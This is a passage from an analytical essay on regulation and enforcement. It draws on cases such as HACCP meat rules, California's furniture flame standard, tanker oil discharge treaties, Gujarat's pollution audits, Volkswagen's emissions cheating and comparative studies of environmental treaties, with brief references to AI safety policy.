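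American meat inspection changed in this way after 1993, when undercooked hamburgers from one restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. Inspectors had been judging carcasses largely by sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Under rules issued in 1996, each plant has to:

1. list the hazards in its own production process;
2. find the points where it can control them, such as cooking or chilling;
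3. set a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature;
4. monitor the limits, keep records and correct any failures.

The inspector does not need to know the best way to run the plant. This is useful when the operator knows much more than the regulator, because the people who know the machinery have to work out how to run it safely. They may also find problems the regulator would never have thought to ask about. Some recent laws require AI developers to produce safety plans for similar reasons.

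A firm can write an impressive plan and then ignore it. Even a sincere firm will tend to take only the precautions that pay for themselves, although the public might benefit from more. Coglianese and Lazer therefore think the regulator still has to check both the plans and whether firms follow them.

Some evidence suggests that planning alone can help. A 1989 Massachusetts law required factories to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry the plans out. The economist Lori Bennear compared factories in states with and without such laws, and found in 2007 that those required to plan had cut their toxic releases more. Those factories also reported on fewer chemicals, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from staying below the reporting thresholds.

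Management-based rules weaken premise 2 in a different way from forcing. Experts need to agree that a certain kind of planning is useful, but not on what each plan should contain.

### California's furniture standard

A government can also be confident about a remedy and be wrong. In 1975 California adopted a standard, Technical Bulletin 117, that required the foam in upholstered furniture to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds. The standard did not mention chemicals, but the cheapest way to pass was to add flame retardants. Because manufacturers did not want to make separate sofas for California, much of the furniture sold elsewhere in the country also contained flame retardants.

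The test used bare foam. In a real sofa the fabric catches fire first, and by the time the fire reaches the foam it is much bigger than the flame in the test. Many fatal furniture fires start with a smouldering cigarette instead of an open flame. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission burned full-sized chairs, it found the treated foam made no significant practical difference. House fire deaths fell after 1975, but they fell across the country as people smoked less and installed smoke alarms.

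Meanwhile the chemicals escaped from the foam into household dust. Researchers found one common group, PBDEs, in the blood of nearly all Americans they tested, with especially high levels in California. Several studies linked exposure before birth to lower IQ. Manufacturers stopped making the main PBDE retardant for furniture in 2004, but a common substitute brought its own problem, as the gases that replaced CFCs had. Many furniture makers switched to chlorinated tris, which clothing companies had stopped using in children's pyjamas in the 1970s because of fears that it caused cancer.

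Chemical companies defended the standard with a government study from 1988, which found that flame retardants gave people 15 times as long to escape. Its lead author, Vytenis Babrauskas, objected that the samples had contained far more retardant than ordinary furniture. The industry also paid for testimony from a burns surgeon, who told California legislators that a baby had died in a fire on an untreated cushion. In 2012 reporters at the *Chicago Tribune* found no record of such a baby.

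In 2013 California replaced the flame test with one that exposes fabric and other materials to a smouldering cigarette. Manufacturers can pass the new test without added chemicals, and it became a national standard in 2021. Since 2020 California has also banned most flame retardants in new furniture.

The 1975 standard required a result that was easy to measure but the wrong one to require. It made foam slower to light in a laboratory, and officials assumed this would save lives. Tests on whole pieces of furniture could have exposed the mistake early. Comparing fire deaths with those in other states could have done so too, but the standard spread through the national market too quickly.

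### When forcing is likely to fail

McGarity thinks that forcing works best when a single substance or product causes the problem. It would not work on a river that has lost its oxygen to sewage, farm runoff and a dozen factories, because there is no single thing to ban. It is also reckless if society could not cope with failure. In the early 1970s some environmentalists wanted to ban the internal combustion engine, but Congress was unwilling to risk that nobody would invent a good replacement. The agency also needs clear legal authority, as the EPA discovered with asbestos.

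Deadlines are difficult to get right. An agency that can never extend them may have to choose between closing an industry and abandoning the rule, but if it extends them too readily, firms will spend their money on lobbying instead of research. Exemptions can also create new opponents of a rule. When the EPA gave small refiners more time to remove lead from petrol, new businesses formed to blend cheap foreign petrol with leaded fuel under the exemption, and then opposed ending it.

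Rules meant to force new technology fail more completely when the companies that face the penalty cannot develop it. In 2007 Congress required American refiners to blend rising amounts of fuel made from grass, wood and crop waste into their petrol. The EPA lowered the 2012 target from 500 million gallons to 8.65 million, but producers made only about 20,000. Refiners had to buy credits for fuel that did not exist, until a court threw out that year's quota in January 2013, objecting that the EPA was punishing them for another industry's failures. Refiners had much less control over whether anyone developed a cheap way to make the fuel than carmakers had over their own technology in 1970. Carmakers could hire chemists, redesign their engines and put pressure on their suppliers, and they stood to lose the American market if they failed.

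## Monitoring, penalties and compliance

American refiners could not comply with a requirement to blend a fuel that hardly anyone made. More often, firms can follow a safety rule but find it cheaper to break it. Whether they break it depends on who can catch them and what happens to them if they are caught.

### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and business offences as well as burglary. A firm that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk, will therefore comply when

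p × F > S

Here *p* is the chance that a violation is detected and punished, *F* is the penalty, and *S* is what the firm saves by breaking the rule. The left-hand side is the expected penalty.

Suppose a company saves $2 million by neglecting the filters at its chemical plant and has a 1 in 20 chance of being punished. To deter the company, the penalty has to exceed $2 million ÷ (1/20) = $40 million. With a $10 million fine, the expected penalty is only $500,000, so the company would go on polluting.

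The chance of punishment is often this small because an inspector has to visit, the inspector has to notice the problem, and the agency has to win in court. If the chances of these in a given year are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/5, the chance of punishment is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/20. Doubling any of the three chances halves the necessary penalty to $20 million, so an agency with plenty of inspectors and a poor record in court might do better to hire lawyers than more inspectors.

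Only the product of *p* and *F* matters in this formula, so the cheapest policy in theory is to employ almost no inspectors and threaten enormous fines. Becker pointed this out, but added that it could fail because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive. He also cited American estimates for seven serious crimes, including robbery and car theft, in which the likelihood of conviction usually deterred people more than the severity of the sentence. These estimates are only a loose guide to how companies respond to penalties.

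A firm cannot pay more than it is worth, which limits fines just as it limits lawsuits. If the chemical plant's owner is worth $10 million, the chance of punishment has to be above 1 in 5 to deter a violation, whatever maximum fine the law allows. Fines set as a share of turnover, as in the European Union's AI law, grow with the firm but do not solve this problem for small firms. Very large fines for small offences also give a firm good reason to hide a minor leak instead of reporting it.

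### Why firms often comply anyway

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that most American factories seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, even though inspectors came rarely and seldom fined the violators they found. The formula predicts much less compliance, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle examined Norwegian records in 2006 and found that firms often broke minor rules. Serious violations were less common, and firms had reason to expect harsh punishment for them.

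Still, firms have other reasons to comply. A convicted firm can lose customers, loans and the goodwill of its neighbours. Many managers also think breaking the law is wrong, and Becker's model allows for this by including a person's willingness to commit an illegal act as a separate factor.

Firms also fear closure. If the chemical plant is worth $100 million to its owner and the regulator can shut it permanently, a 1 in 20 chance of losing it is an expected loss of $5 million, well above the $2 million saving. But the threat works only if the owner believes the regulator would carry it out. Closing a plant puts people out of work, so a regulator with no milder penalty may do nothing.

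### From persuasion to closure

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way round this problem in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They recommended that regulators start gently and become harsher only if a firm does not respond:

1. Persuade the firm to fix the problem.
2. Send a formal warning.
3. Impose a civil fine.
4. Prosecute.
5. Suspend the firm's licence.
6. Revoke it.

They drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. Persuasion takes few resources, and many violations come from ignorance or carelessness. Treating a well-meaning manager as a criminal can turn a cooperative firm into one that hides its records and fights every order. But persuasion works better when both sides know the regulator can escalate. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator should become gentler again.

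Graduated enforcement has a weakness when firms care only about money. Suppose inspectors visit each factory once every ten years on average, and a first violation brings only a warning. A factory can break the rule for about ten years before it is warned, and only then start complying. The approach therefore needs fairly frequent visits, or enough firms that would comply without them. It is also unsuitable where a first violation could cause a disaster, because the warning would come too late. In those cases, it makes more sense to require a licence before anyone operates the technology.

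Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat have a similar range of penalties. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) linked 8,627 inspections of factories there to 4,269 later actions, from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. In the year before their study, about a quarter of the plants received a citation and about a tenth lost their water or power at least once. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limits. Many plants still violated the limits, mainly because the regulator had poor information about their pollution.

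### Oil tankers

The clearest evidence on monitoring comes from shipping, where governments tried two kinds of rule against the same pollution.

After delivering their cargo, oil tankers used to fill some of their tanks with seawater, called ballast, to keep the ship stable, and rinse out the others. Oil clinging to the tank walls mixed with the water, and crews pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port. Mitchell (1995) estimates in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* that an average voyage lost about 0.4 percent of its cargo this way, or 400 tonnes. Across the world's fleet, this came to a million tonnes or more a year, twice as much as accidents spilled.

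An international treaty, MARPOL, limited these discharges to 1/15,000 of a tanker's cargo capacity over a whole voyage. For a ship carrying 100,000 tonnes, that is less than 7 tonnes instead of the usual 400. The treaty also required large tankers built before 1980 to have either separate ballast tanks, which keep the seawater away from oil, or a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Large tankers built after 1982 needed both.

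Shipping companies much preferred the discharge limits to the equipment rules. Separate tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the waste could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Most shipping countries opposed the equipment rules and accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

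Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found that almost all owners installed the equipment the treaty required, while many crews ignored the discharge limits, even though the limits cost less to follow. The main difference between the two sets of rules was who could detect and punish violations.

| Rule | Who could detect a violation | Who could punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 miles of a coast: no visible oil | Aircraft and naval patrols | Courts of the country that detected it |
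| Farther out: at most 60 litres per mile | Aircraft and naval patrols | Courts of the country where the ship is registered |
| Whole voyage: at most 1/15,000 of capacity | Inspectors in oil-exporting ports | Courts of either country |
| Required equipment | Inspectors in any port, and anyone overseeing the ship's construction | Courts of the country that detected it, which could also detain the ship |

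A crew could discharge oil at night, and it was hard to prove which ship had left a slick. Countries that registered ships for a fee had little interest in prosecuting their customers. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could have caught many violators, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped too much. But exporting countries had little reason to inspect, since the oil mostly washed up on other countries' beaches and inspections would have delayed their own exports. The $17,000 saving was also a weaker incentive than it seems, because the recovered oil often belonged to the owner of the cargo rather than the company running the ship.

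A missing ballast tank, by contrast, stays missing for the life of the ship. To build a tanker without one, an owner would have needed the shipyard, the insurer and the classification society (a private body that inspects and certifies ships) to cooperate. Port officials already checked ships' certificates, so checking one more took little extra work. They could also keep a ship in port without waiting for a court, and the owner earned nothing from the ship while it was held.

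This is unusually good evidence because the two rules covered the same countries in the same years, and owners had strong financial reasons to violate both. Governments took a long time to find the better rule. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, notes that when the United States took over from Britain as the main advocate of controls, it could learn from more than fifteen years of failed policies.

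Installing equipment is a change in behaviour, but it does not guarantee less pollution. Separate ballast tanks come close, because they keep oil out of the ballast water whatever the crew does. Other equipment has to work properly every day to prevent pollution. Ships now carry systems to kill foreign species in ballast water, and Riviera's *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges* criticises the rules for requiring approval of the system but no regular check on the water that comes out.

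Ships also produce oily waste in their engine rooms. In 2002 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cited an estimate that ships' routine illegal discharges still released as much oil each year as more than eight *Exxon Valdez* spills. Crews can also trick the instruments that monitor discharges. On the tanker *Evridiki*, the chief engineer trapped fresh water in the pipe leading to the oil meter, so the meter showed clean water while the ship pumped out oily waste. Blank Rome's *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue* reports that in 2022 an American court fined the ship's owner $2 million and its manager $1.1 million, and put both on probation for five years with outside audits.

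### Inspections chosen at random

It is hard to tell whether inspections make workplaces safer, because inspectors tend to visit dangerous ones. If they come after a bad accident, injuries often fall the next year anyway, since the bad year was unusual. Comparing workplaces that inspectors visit with ones they don't can therefore make inspections look either more or less effective than they are.

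California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings.

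The fall in compensation costs suggests that workplaces became safer, not just that managers reported fewer injuries after an inspection, because severe injuries are hard to hide and account for much of the cost. The 26 percent fall in costs is probably a less reliable figure than the 9 percent fall in injuries, since a few very expensive injuries can change it a lot.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later study by the same three researchers of a federal programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. In results published in 2023, they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, which was again a fall of about 9 percent.

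American fines for safety violations are usually modest, so the deterrence condition alone probably does not explain these results. Inspectors also point out hazards that managers have missed, and their visits remind firms that someone is checking. A 9 percent reduction in injuries is worth having, but most injuries still happen.

### Who pays the auditor

Governments short of inspectors often let firms hire private auditors instead, which gives the auditors a reason to please the firms. Classification societies, which certify ships, have the same problem. Maritime Reporter (1992) warned that they competed so fiercely for business that the owner of a substandard ship was likely to find one willing to certify it.

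Gujarat has required private audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The system had safeguards, such as rules that an auditor could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up the numbers.

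Duflo and her co-authors worked with the regulator to test a different system. All 473 eligible plants in two regions took part, and a lottery put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning.
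- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

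| Share of smoke readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| According to the engineers | 19 percent | 14 percent |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than the auditors' character.

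The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants cut the most, because they faced the harshest punishment if their emissions were reported honestly. The experiment made the regulator more likely to find out about violations it was already willing to punish, without increasing any penalty.

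Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, for instance, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

In a 2018 paper, the same researchers also tested whether more government inspections would help. Plants that received extra inspections reduced their pollution very little. Inspectors already aimed many of their visits at the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly found smaller violations that the regulator rarely punished. In terms of the formula, the extra inspections raised the chance of detection much more than the chance of punishment.

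### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen passed US emissions tests by programming its diesel cars to pollute less during them. American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published routine. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that recognised this routine from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and mostly off on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

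Researchers, not regulators, discovered Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show Europeans that diesel cars could be clean, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University to test some in America. The engineers drove three cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and in 2014 reported that two of them, both Volkswagens, were far over the emissions limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

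The emissions scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs. In hindsight, cheating was clearly not worth it. But a firm's decision depends on the penalty it expects, and past cases gave the managers responsible little reason to expect one this large. In the 1970s Volkswagen had paid a fine of only $120,000 over devices that switched off pollution controls. In 1998 seven makers of lorry engines paid a total of $83 million in civil penalties for software that had a similar effect, though they also had to spend much more on cleaner engines.

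Europe's testing system was even easier to cheat, because a carmaker could choose which country's authority approved a model and pay the laboratory that tested it, much as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. After the scandal, governments tested other makers' diesels and found that many emitted several times more on the road than in the laboratory. Since 2017 the EU has also required road tests.

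### Illegal CFCs

Cheating is harder to hide when someone measures the pollution itself. By 2010 the members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed to stop almost all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, and they were reporting almost none. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Slow leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the increase, so someone was probably making the gas again.

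The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam. In 2019 scientists used wind patterns and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The treaty's trade restrictions applied to countries outside it, and China was a member, so it was up to the Chinese government to stop the factories. It inspected foam makers, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted some offenders. Global emissions in 2019 were about a quarter lower than in 2018 and close to their level before the cheating began.

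Catching the illegal producers took some luck, because the stations in Korea and Japan happened to be downwind. Much of the world has no station close enough to locate a source. Scientists never traced the rest of the increase. The illegal production had gone on for about six years before anyone reported it, and the foam made in that time will leak for decades.

### Information asymmetry and capture

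Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, but regulators took years to find out. When a firm knows so much more than its regulator, the regulator may end up relying on the firm's own staff.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let aircraft makers' own employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. It doesn't have enough engineers to do it all, and Boeing's engineers know Boeing's planes best. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave software that could push the plane's nose down much more power to do so. The officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived those officials, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines.

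A regulator may also come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Companies care far more about the rules that govern them than individual members of the public do. Officials may also hope for jobs in the industry, or spend so much time with its staff that they come to see problems the same way.

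The agency that policed offshore oil drilling in the US until 2010 also collected the government's income from it, so it had a reason to keep production going. In 2008 investigators found that some of its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. After an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* rig killed 11 workers in 2010 and caused a huge spill, the government split the agency up.

Capture is easier to allege than to prove. An agency that sends a polluter a friendly letter may be captured, or it may be on the first step of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The agency's response when the polluter ignores the letter is better evidence. In Gujarat, readings clustered just below the limit, which could have meant that officials had set the limit where factories could easily meet it. The engineers' measurements ruled this out, because real emissions did not cluster there.

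Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public interest groups access to the same information as the regulator and a seat in its negotiations with firms. Such groups can have biases and donors, but they make it harder for officials and a company to settle things quietly. Outsiders exposed both Volkswagen and the CFC-11 factories using their own instruments, and they didn't need the offenders' permission to take measurements.

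### What makes a rule checkable

A legislator who wants a rule to pass the enforcement condition can look for five features:

1. **Violations leave something to find.** A missing tank is still missing when the ship reaches port, but an oil slick drifts away.
2. **The people checking do not depend on the firm.** They may work for the state or for a private company, as long as the firm does not choose them or set their pay.
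3. **The firm cannot prepare for the check.** Inspectors arrive unannounced or measure the product in ordinary use.
4. **There are few places to check.** Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, quotes a comparison between the small number of factories that made ozone-depleting chemicals and the millions of people who could trade in endangered species.
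5. **Whoever finds a violation can act on it.** A port official who can detain a ship does not have to persuade another country to prosecute.

The penalty must also be large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition, but each of these features makes punishment more likely and so lowers the penalty needed.

None of the five depends on experts agreeing about the size of the risk. When tankers were installing separate tanks, everyone knew that oil killed seabirds, but scientists still disagreed about how much the discharges harmed fish and other marine life. Port officials could check whether a tanker had the tanks without settling that question. Premise 3 can therefore hold when premise 1 fails.

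Expert agreement can still help enforcement indirectly. Legislators will fund more inspectors, and judges will be more willing to impose heavy penalties, if they believe the danger is serious. Staff at British slaughterhouses broke the BSE rules partly because officials kept telling them beef was safe.

Legislators can't always choose a rule that is easy to check. Mitchell warns that the nature of a problem influences both how governments write a treaty and how well people obey it. Negotiators may have been able to write strict rules on CFCs partly because only a few large factories made the chemicals, and the same rules might fail against millions of wildlife traders. A rule that is easy to check may also do no good, as California found when it required furniture foam to pass a small-flame test.

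## What comparisons of many cases show

Single cases such as the ozone treaty and the catalytic converter count against the claim that expert agreement is necessary, but they do not show how often or how much agreement helps. To find that out, researchers have to compare many cases, including failures and forgotten rules.

### Why famous cases mislead

People tend to argue from the successes they know about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at the governor's request, gives pesticide rules and building codes as examples of evidence-based policy that let industry thrive while limiting risks. To support the pesticide example, it notes that California's farms took in $59.4 billion in 2023. That figure shows that farming survived the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules made anyone safer.

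Studying successful rules alone shows little about why they worked. Suppose a country adopts 100 safety rules, 80 of them after experts agreed on the risk, and half the rules in each group work. Experts had agreed in 40 of the 50 successes and 40 of the 50 failures, so agreement made no difference. A historian who studies only the successes will find agreement in most of them and may wrongly conclude that it leads to success.

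Favourable conditions also tend to occur together. The ozone treaty had credible forecasts, a handful of producers, cheap first steps and trade restrictions, so it is impossible to tell from its success which of these it needed. Mitchell argues that comparing several treaties makes it easier to distinguish the "active ingredients" from features that had no effect.

### Odds of 19 to 1 and 1 to 8

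The Oslo-Seattle project, which Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues published in 2002, compared 14 international regimes, meaning treaties together with the rules and organisations that governments build around them. Twelve were environmental, and the other two dealt with satellite communication and nuclear weapons. The researchers split the regimes into parts and periods, which gave 44 cases, 37 of them usable. Young's figures on how often treaties change behaviour and solve problems come from these 37 cases.

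The team wrote a case study of each regime and then turned it into scores. Three of the things they scored matter most here:

- how far the countries' interests conflicted;
- how uncertain the knowledge of the problem was;
- how capable the institutions were, which depended on voting rules, leadership and whether the countries that wanted action had the power to get it.

Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) found in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* that when capable institutions dealt with a fairly well-understood problem that involved little conflict, the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1, a 95 percent chance. When weak institutions faced a high-conflict problem and great uncertainty, the odds were 1 to 8, or about an 11 percent chance.

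The gap is huge, but it does not show how much each of the three conditions matters, because all three differ between the two situations. On its own, conflict of interest mattered less than the team had expected, but it did serious damage when knowledge was also poor. One likely reason is that when the facts are unclear, any country that expects to lose from a rule can deny that there is a problem, instead of only arguing about who should pay. Tobacco companies used uncertainty in the same way.

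### A second set of treaties

The International Regimes Database covers 23 regimes, several of which are also in the Oslo-Seattle set. Its creators divided the regimes into 92 elements. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently scored 80 of these, and one expert scored each of the other 12. The resulting 172 sets of scores are not 172 independent cases, because most elements were scored twice.

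Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, who between them had worked on both projects, ran the same analyses on both sets of data. The table shows the average correlation between each of four conditions and success, after allowing for one other condition at a time. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect link, and 0 is no link.

| | Oslo-Seattle: behaviour improved | Oslo-Seattle: problem solved | Database: countries complied | Database: problem eased |
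|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly understood problem | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Conflicting interests | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Majority voting | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Power held by countries that want action | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.15 |

Poor understanding goes with worse results in every column, but the link is modest, since a correlation of −0.3 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. In the database, conflict of interest does about as much harm as poor understanding. The combination again hurts efforts to ease the problem, though less than in the Oslo-Seattle cases, and it has no special effect on compliance.

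The results on power seem to contradict each other. Breitmeier and colleagues found a partial explanation by separating cases where interests clashed from cases where they mostly matched. In the database, the power held by countries that wanted action correlated with compliance at 0.53 when conflict was highest and at −0.14 when there was little. This makes sense, because countries need to pressure others only when the others resist.

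Friendly relations between countries are neither necessary nor sufficient for a treaty to succeed. Young points out that countries on generally friendly terms managed Atlantic tuna badly, while Cold War rivals created a successful regime for Antarctica.

### Knowledge appears in most recipes for success

Correlations treat each condition separately, so Breitmeier and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to find combinations that work. They coded every case "yes" or "no" on each condition, then looked for combinations that went with success whatever the other conditions were. For example, if every treaty with good knowledge and majority voting succeeded, that pair would count as one pathway to success.

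A good understanding of the problem was part of all but one of the pathways to success in the Oslo-Seattle data, and all of those in the database. No other condition mattered as consistently, whether the problem involved much conflict or little.

The one exception was a combination of capable institutions and power held by countries that wanted action. This led to changes in behaviour, but the researchers found no similar combination that solved the problem. This fits Haas's view that governments can cooperate without much science but need it to make good policy.

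Good knowledge was not enough by itself. It always appeared alongside other conditions, and many pathways to failure did not involve great uncertainty.

This method mainly identifies combinations of conditions that are sufficient for a treaty to succeed. A treaty can succeed without following any of these pathways, so they don't show that good knowledge is almost necessary. Some of the pathways also rest on only a few treaties.

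Governments can gain the knowledge they need after they start regulating. In the Oslo-Seattle cases, regimes that improved knowledge of the problem were much more likely to change behaviour, with a correlation of about 0.6. The link was weaker in the database, at about 0.3 for compliance. Some of the correlation may reflect the reverse effect, since successful treaties probably attract more money for research. But it supports the ozone treaty's approach of acting first and reviewing the science later.

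### Enforcement and compliance

Treaties can encourage compliance by threatening penalties, or by offering advice, money and negotiation to countries that have trouble complying. Breitmeier and colleagues found that neither approach clearly worked better. Countries were also not much more likely to comply with legally binding rules than with non-binding ones, and binding rules were associated with less progress on the problem. Detailed and demanding rules were associated with more compliance and more progress.

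These findings concern how treaties treat governments, so they don't count against premise 3, the enforcement condition. A government that joins because it gets help may still fine its own factories, and a factory that saves money by polluting has a stronger reason to cheat than a country that wants the treaty to work. The tanker rules show how much inspection matters when companies can save money by polluting.

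### The same science and different laws

Countries with access to the same research regulate the same hazard at different times, so agreement among experts is not enough to produce regulation. In *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations*, Coad, Biggi and Giuliani (2021) compared when countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and when they made drivers wear seat belts. Countries that acted early on one hazard were not much more likely to act early on another, and a country's wealth was often a poor predictor of how early it acted.

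The United States is an example of this inconsistency. It banned most uses of DDT in 1972, more than two decades before it banned leaded petrol and half a century before it banned the last imported type of asbestos. It still leaves seat-belt use and smoking in restaurants to the states.

Anyone could read the research on lead or asbestos, so the state of the science cannot explain most of these differences in timing. A late ban is not always a mistake. Some countries kept DDT because it kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria, and a country with no malaria gives up much less by banning it. The dates show when a law took effect but not whether anyone obeyed it.

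International agreements may bring the dates of national bans closer together. *Implementation of National Policies for a Total Asbestos Ban* (Lin, Chien and colleagues, 2019) found that, among 108 countries, those that had joined both a labour treaty on asbestos and a treaty on hazardous waste were more likely to ban asbestos. The link was stronger where governments were more effective. But a government that already plans a ban has less reason to avoid these treaties, so joining them may partly reflect that plan rather than cause the ban.

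### One hundred risks chosen at random

Researchers can avoid the problem of famous cases by choosing cases at random. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues did this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005) to find out which of the two was more cautious. They collected nearly 12,000 mentions of risks from academic and official lists, merged the duplicates into 2,878 separate risks, and drew 100 of them at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they judged whether Europe or the US had the stricter rules.

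| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| One side always stricter | 20 (Europe 11, US 9) |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| The US became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The average difference was close to zero. The researchers scored a tie whenever they could not tell which side was stricter, and they found no information on 12 of the risks, so the results make the two sides look somewhat more alike than they were.

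Only five of the 100 risks fit Vogel's view, based on well-known cases, that Europe overtook the US in strictness around 1990. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) compare scholars who generalise from prominent cases to the blind men in the fable who each touch one part of an elephant. In Wiener and colleagues' own case studies, Europe became stricter on modified food and toxic chemicals, while the US became stricter on smoking and fine airborne particles.

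Vogel replied that his claim was about important risks that businesses cause. His objection is reasonable because the random sample gives a trivial hazard the same weight as a deadly one. But about 80 of the 100 risks came at least partly from business, and the reversal was still rare among them. Wiener and colleagues add that tobacco and fine particles, among the deadliest risks in either study, showed the opposite of the trend Vogel described. They have the better case on the overall pattern, although Vogel may be right about some of the most prominent disputes.

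In an earlier paper, *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) considered five explanations for the differences, including that each government was simply responding to the merits of each risk. None fully fitted. Caution depended more on the particular risk than on the country's general approach to regulation.

The US-Europe comparison is strong evidence that governments with similar access to science make different choices, but it cannot show whether regulation works when governments act before experts agree. Hammitt and colleagues did not record when evidence about each risk emerged, and they scored rules as written, without checking compliance or effects.

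### Few cases, scored in hindsight

The treaty studies do measure results, but they depend heavily on experts' judgement. The experts scored most cases knowing how they had turned out, and someone who knows that a treaty worked may remember its problem as better understood than it was. This could easily happen with the ozone treaty, because the chemistry seems settled today, but forecasts of ozone loss were still changing a few years before governments signed. Such hindsight would make knowledge look more important to a treaty's success than it is.

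Experts also disagree about facts that sound simple. For regimes that appear in both data sets, the two teams often gave different scores for the power of the countries that wanted action. When the scores differed, the database's experts gave the higher one about 70 percent of the time, which suggests that the teams were using different standards.

The statistical models are also rough because there are so few cases. Breitmeier and colleagues used the Oslo-Seattle project's main conditions to sort the database's cases by whether the regime had eased the problem. They got only 63 percent right, when guessing would get about half. An expanded model predicted many of the regimes' improvements over time but none of their declines.

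Mitchell's warning that an easy problem can lead to both strict rules and good results applies to these studies too. The Oslo-Seattle team deliberately chose cases with different kinds of problems. This makes the sample more representative, but it is then harder to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the problem's difficulty. Mitchell's solution is to compare treaties on similar problems, such as several agreements on tuna fishing.

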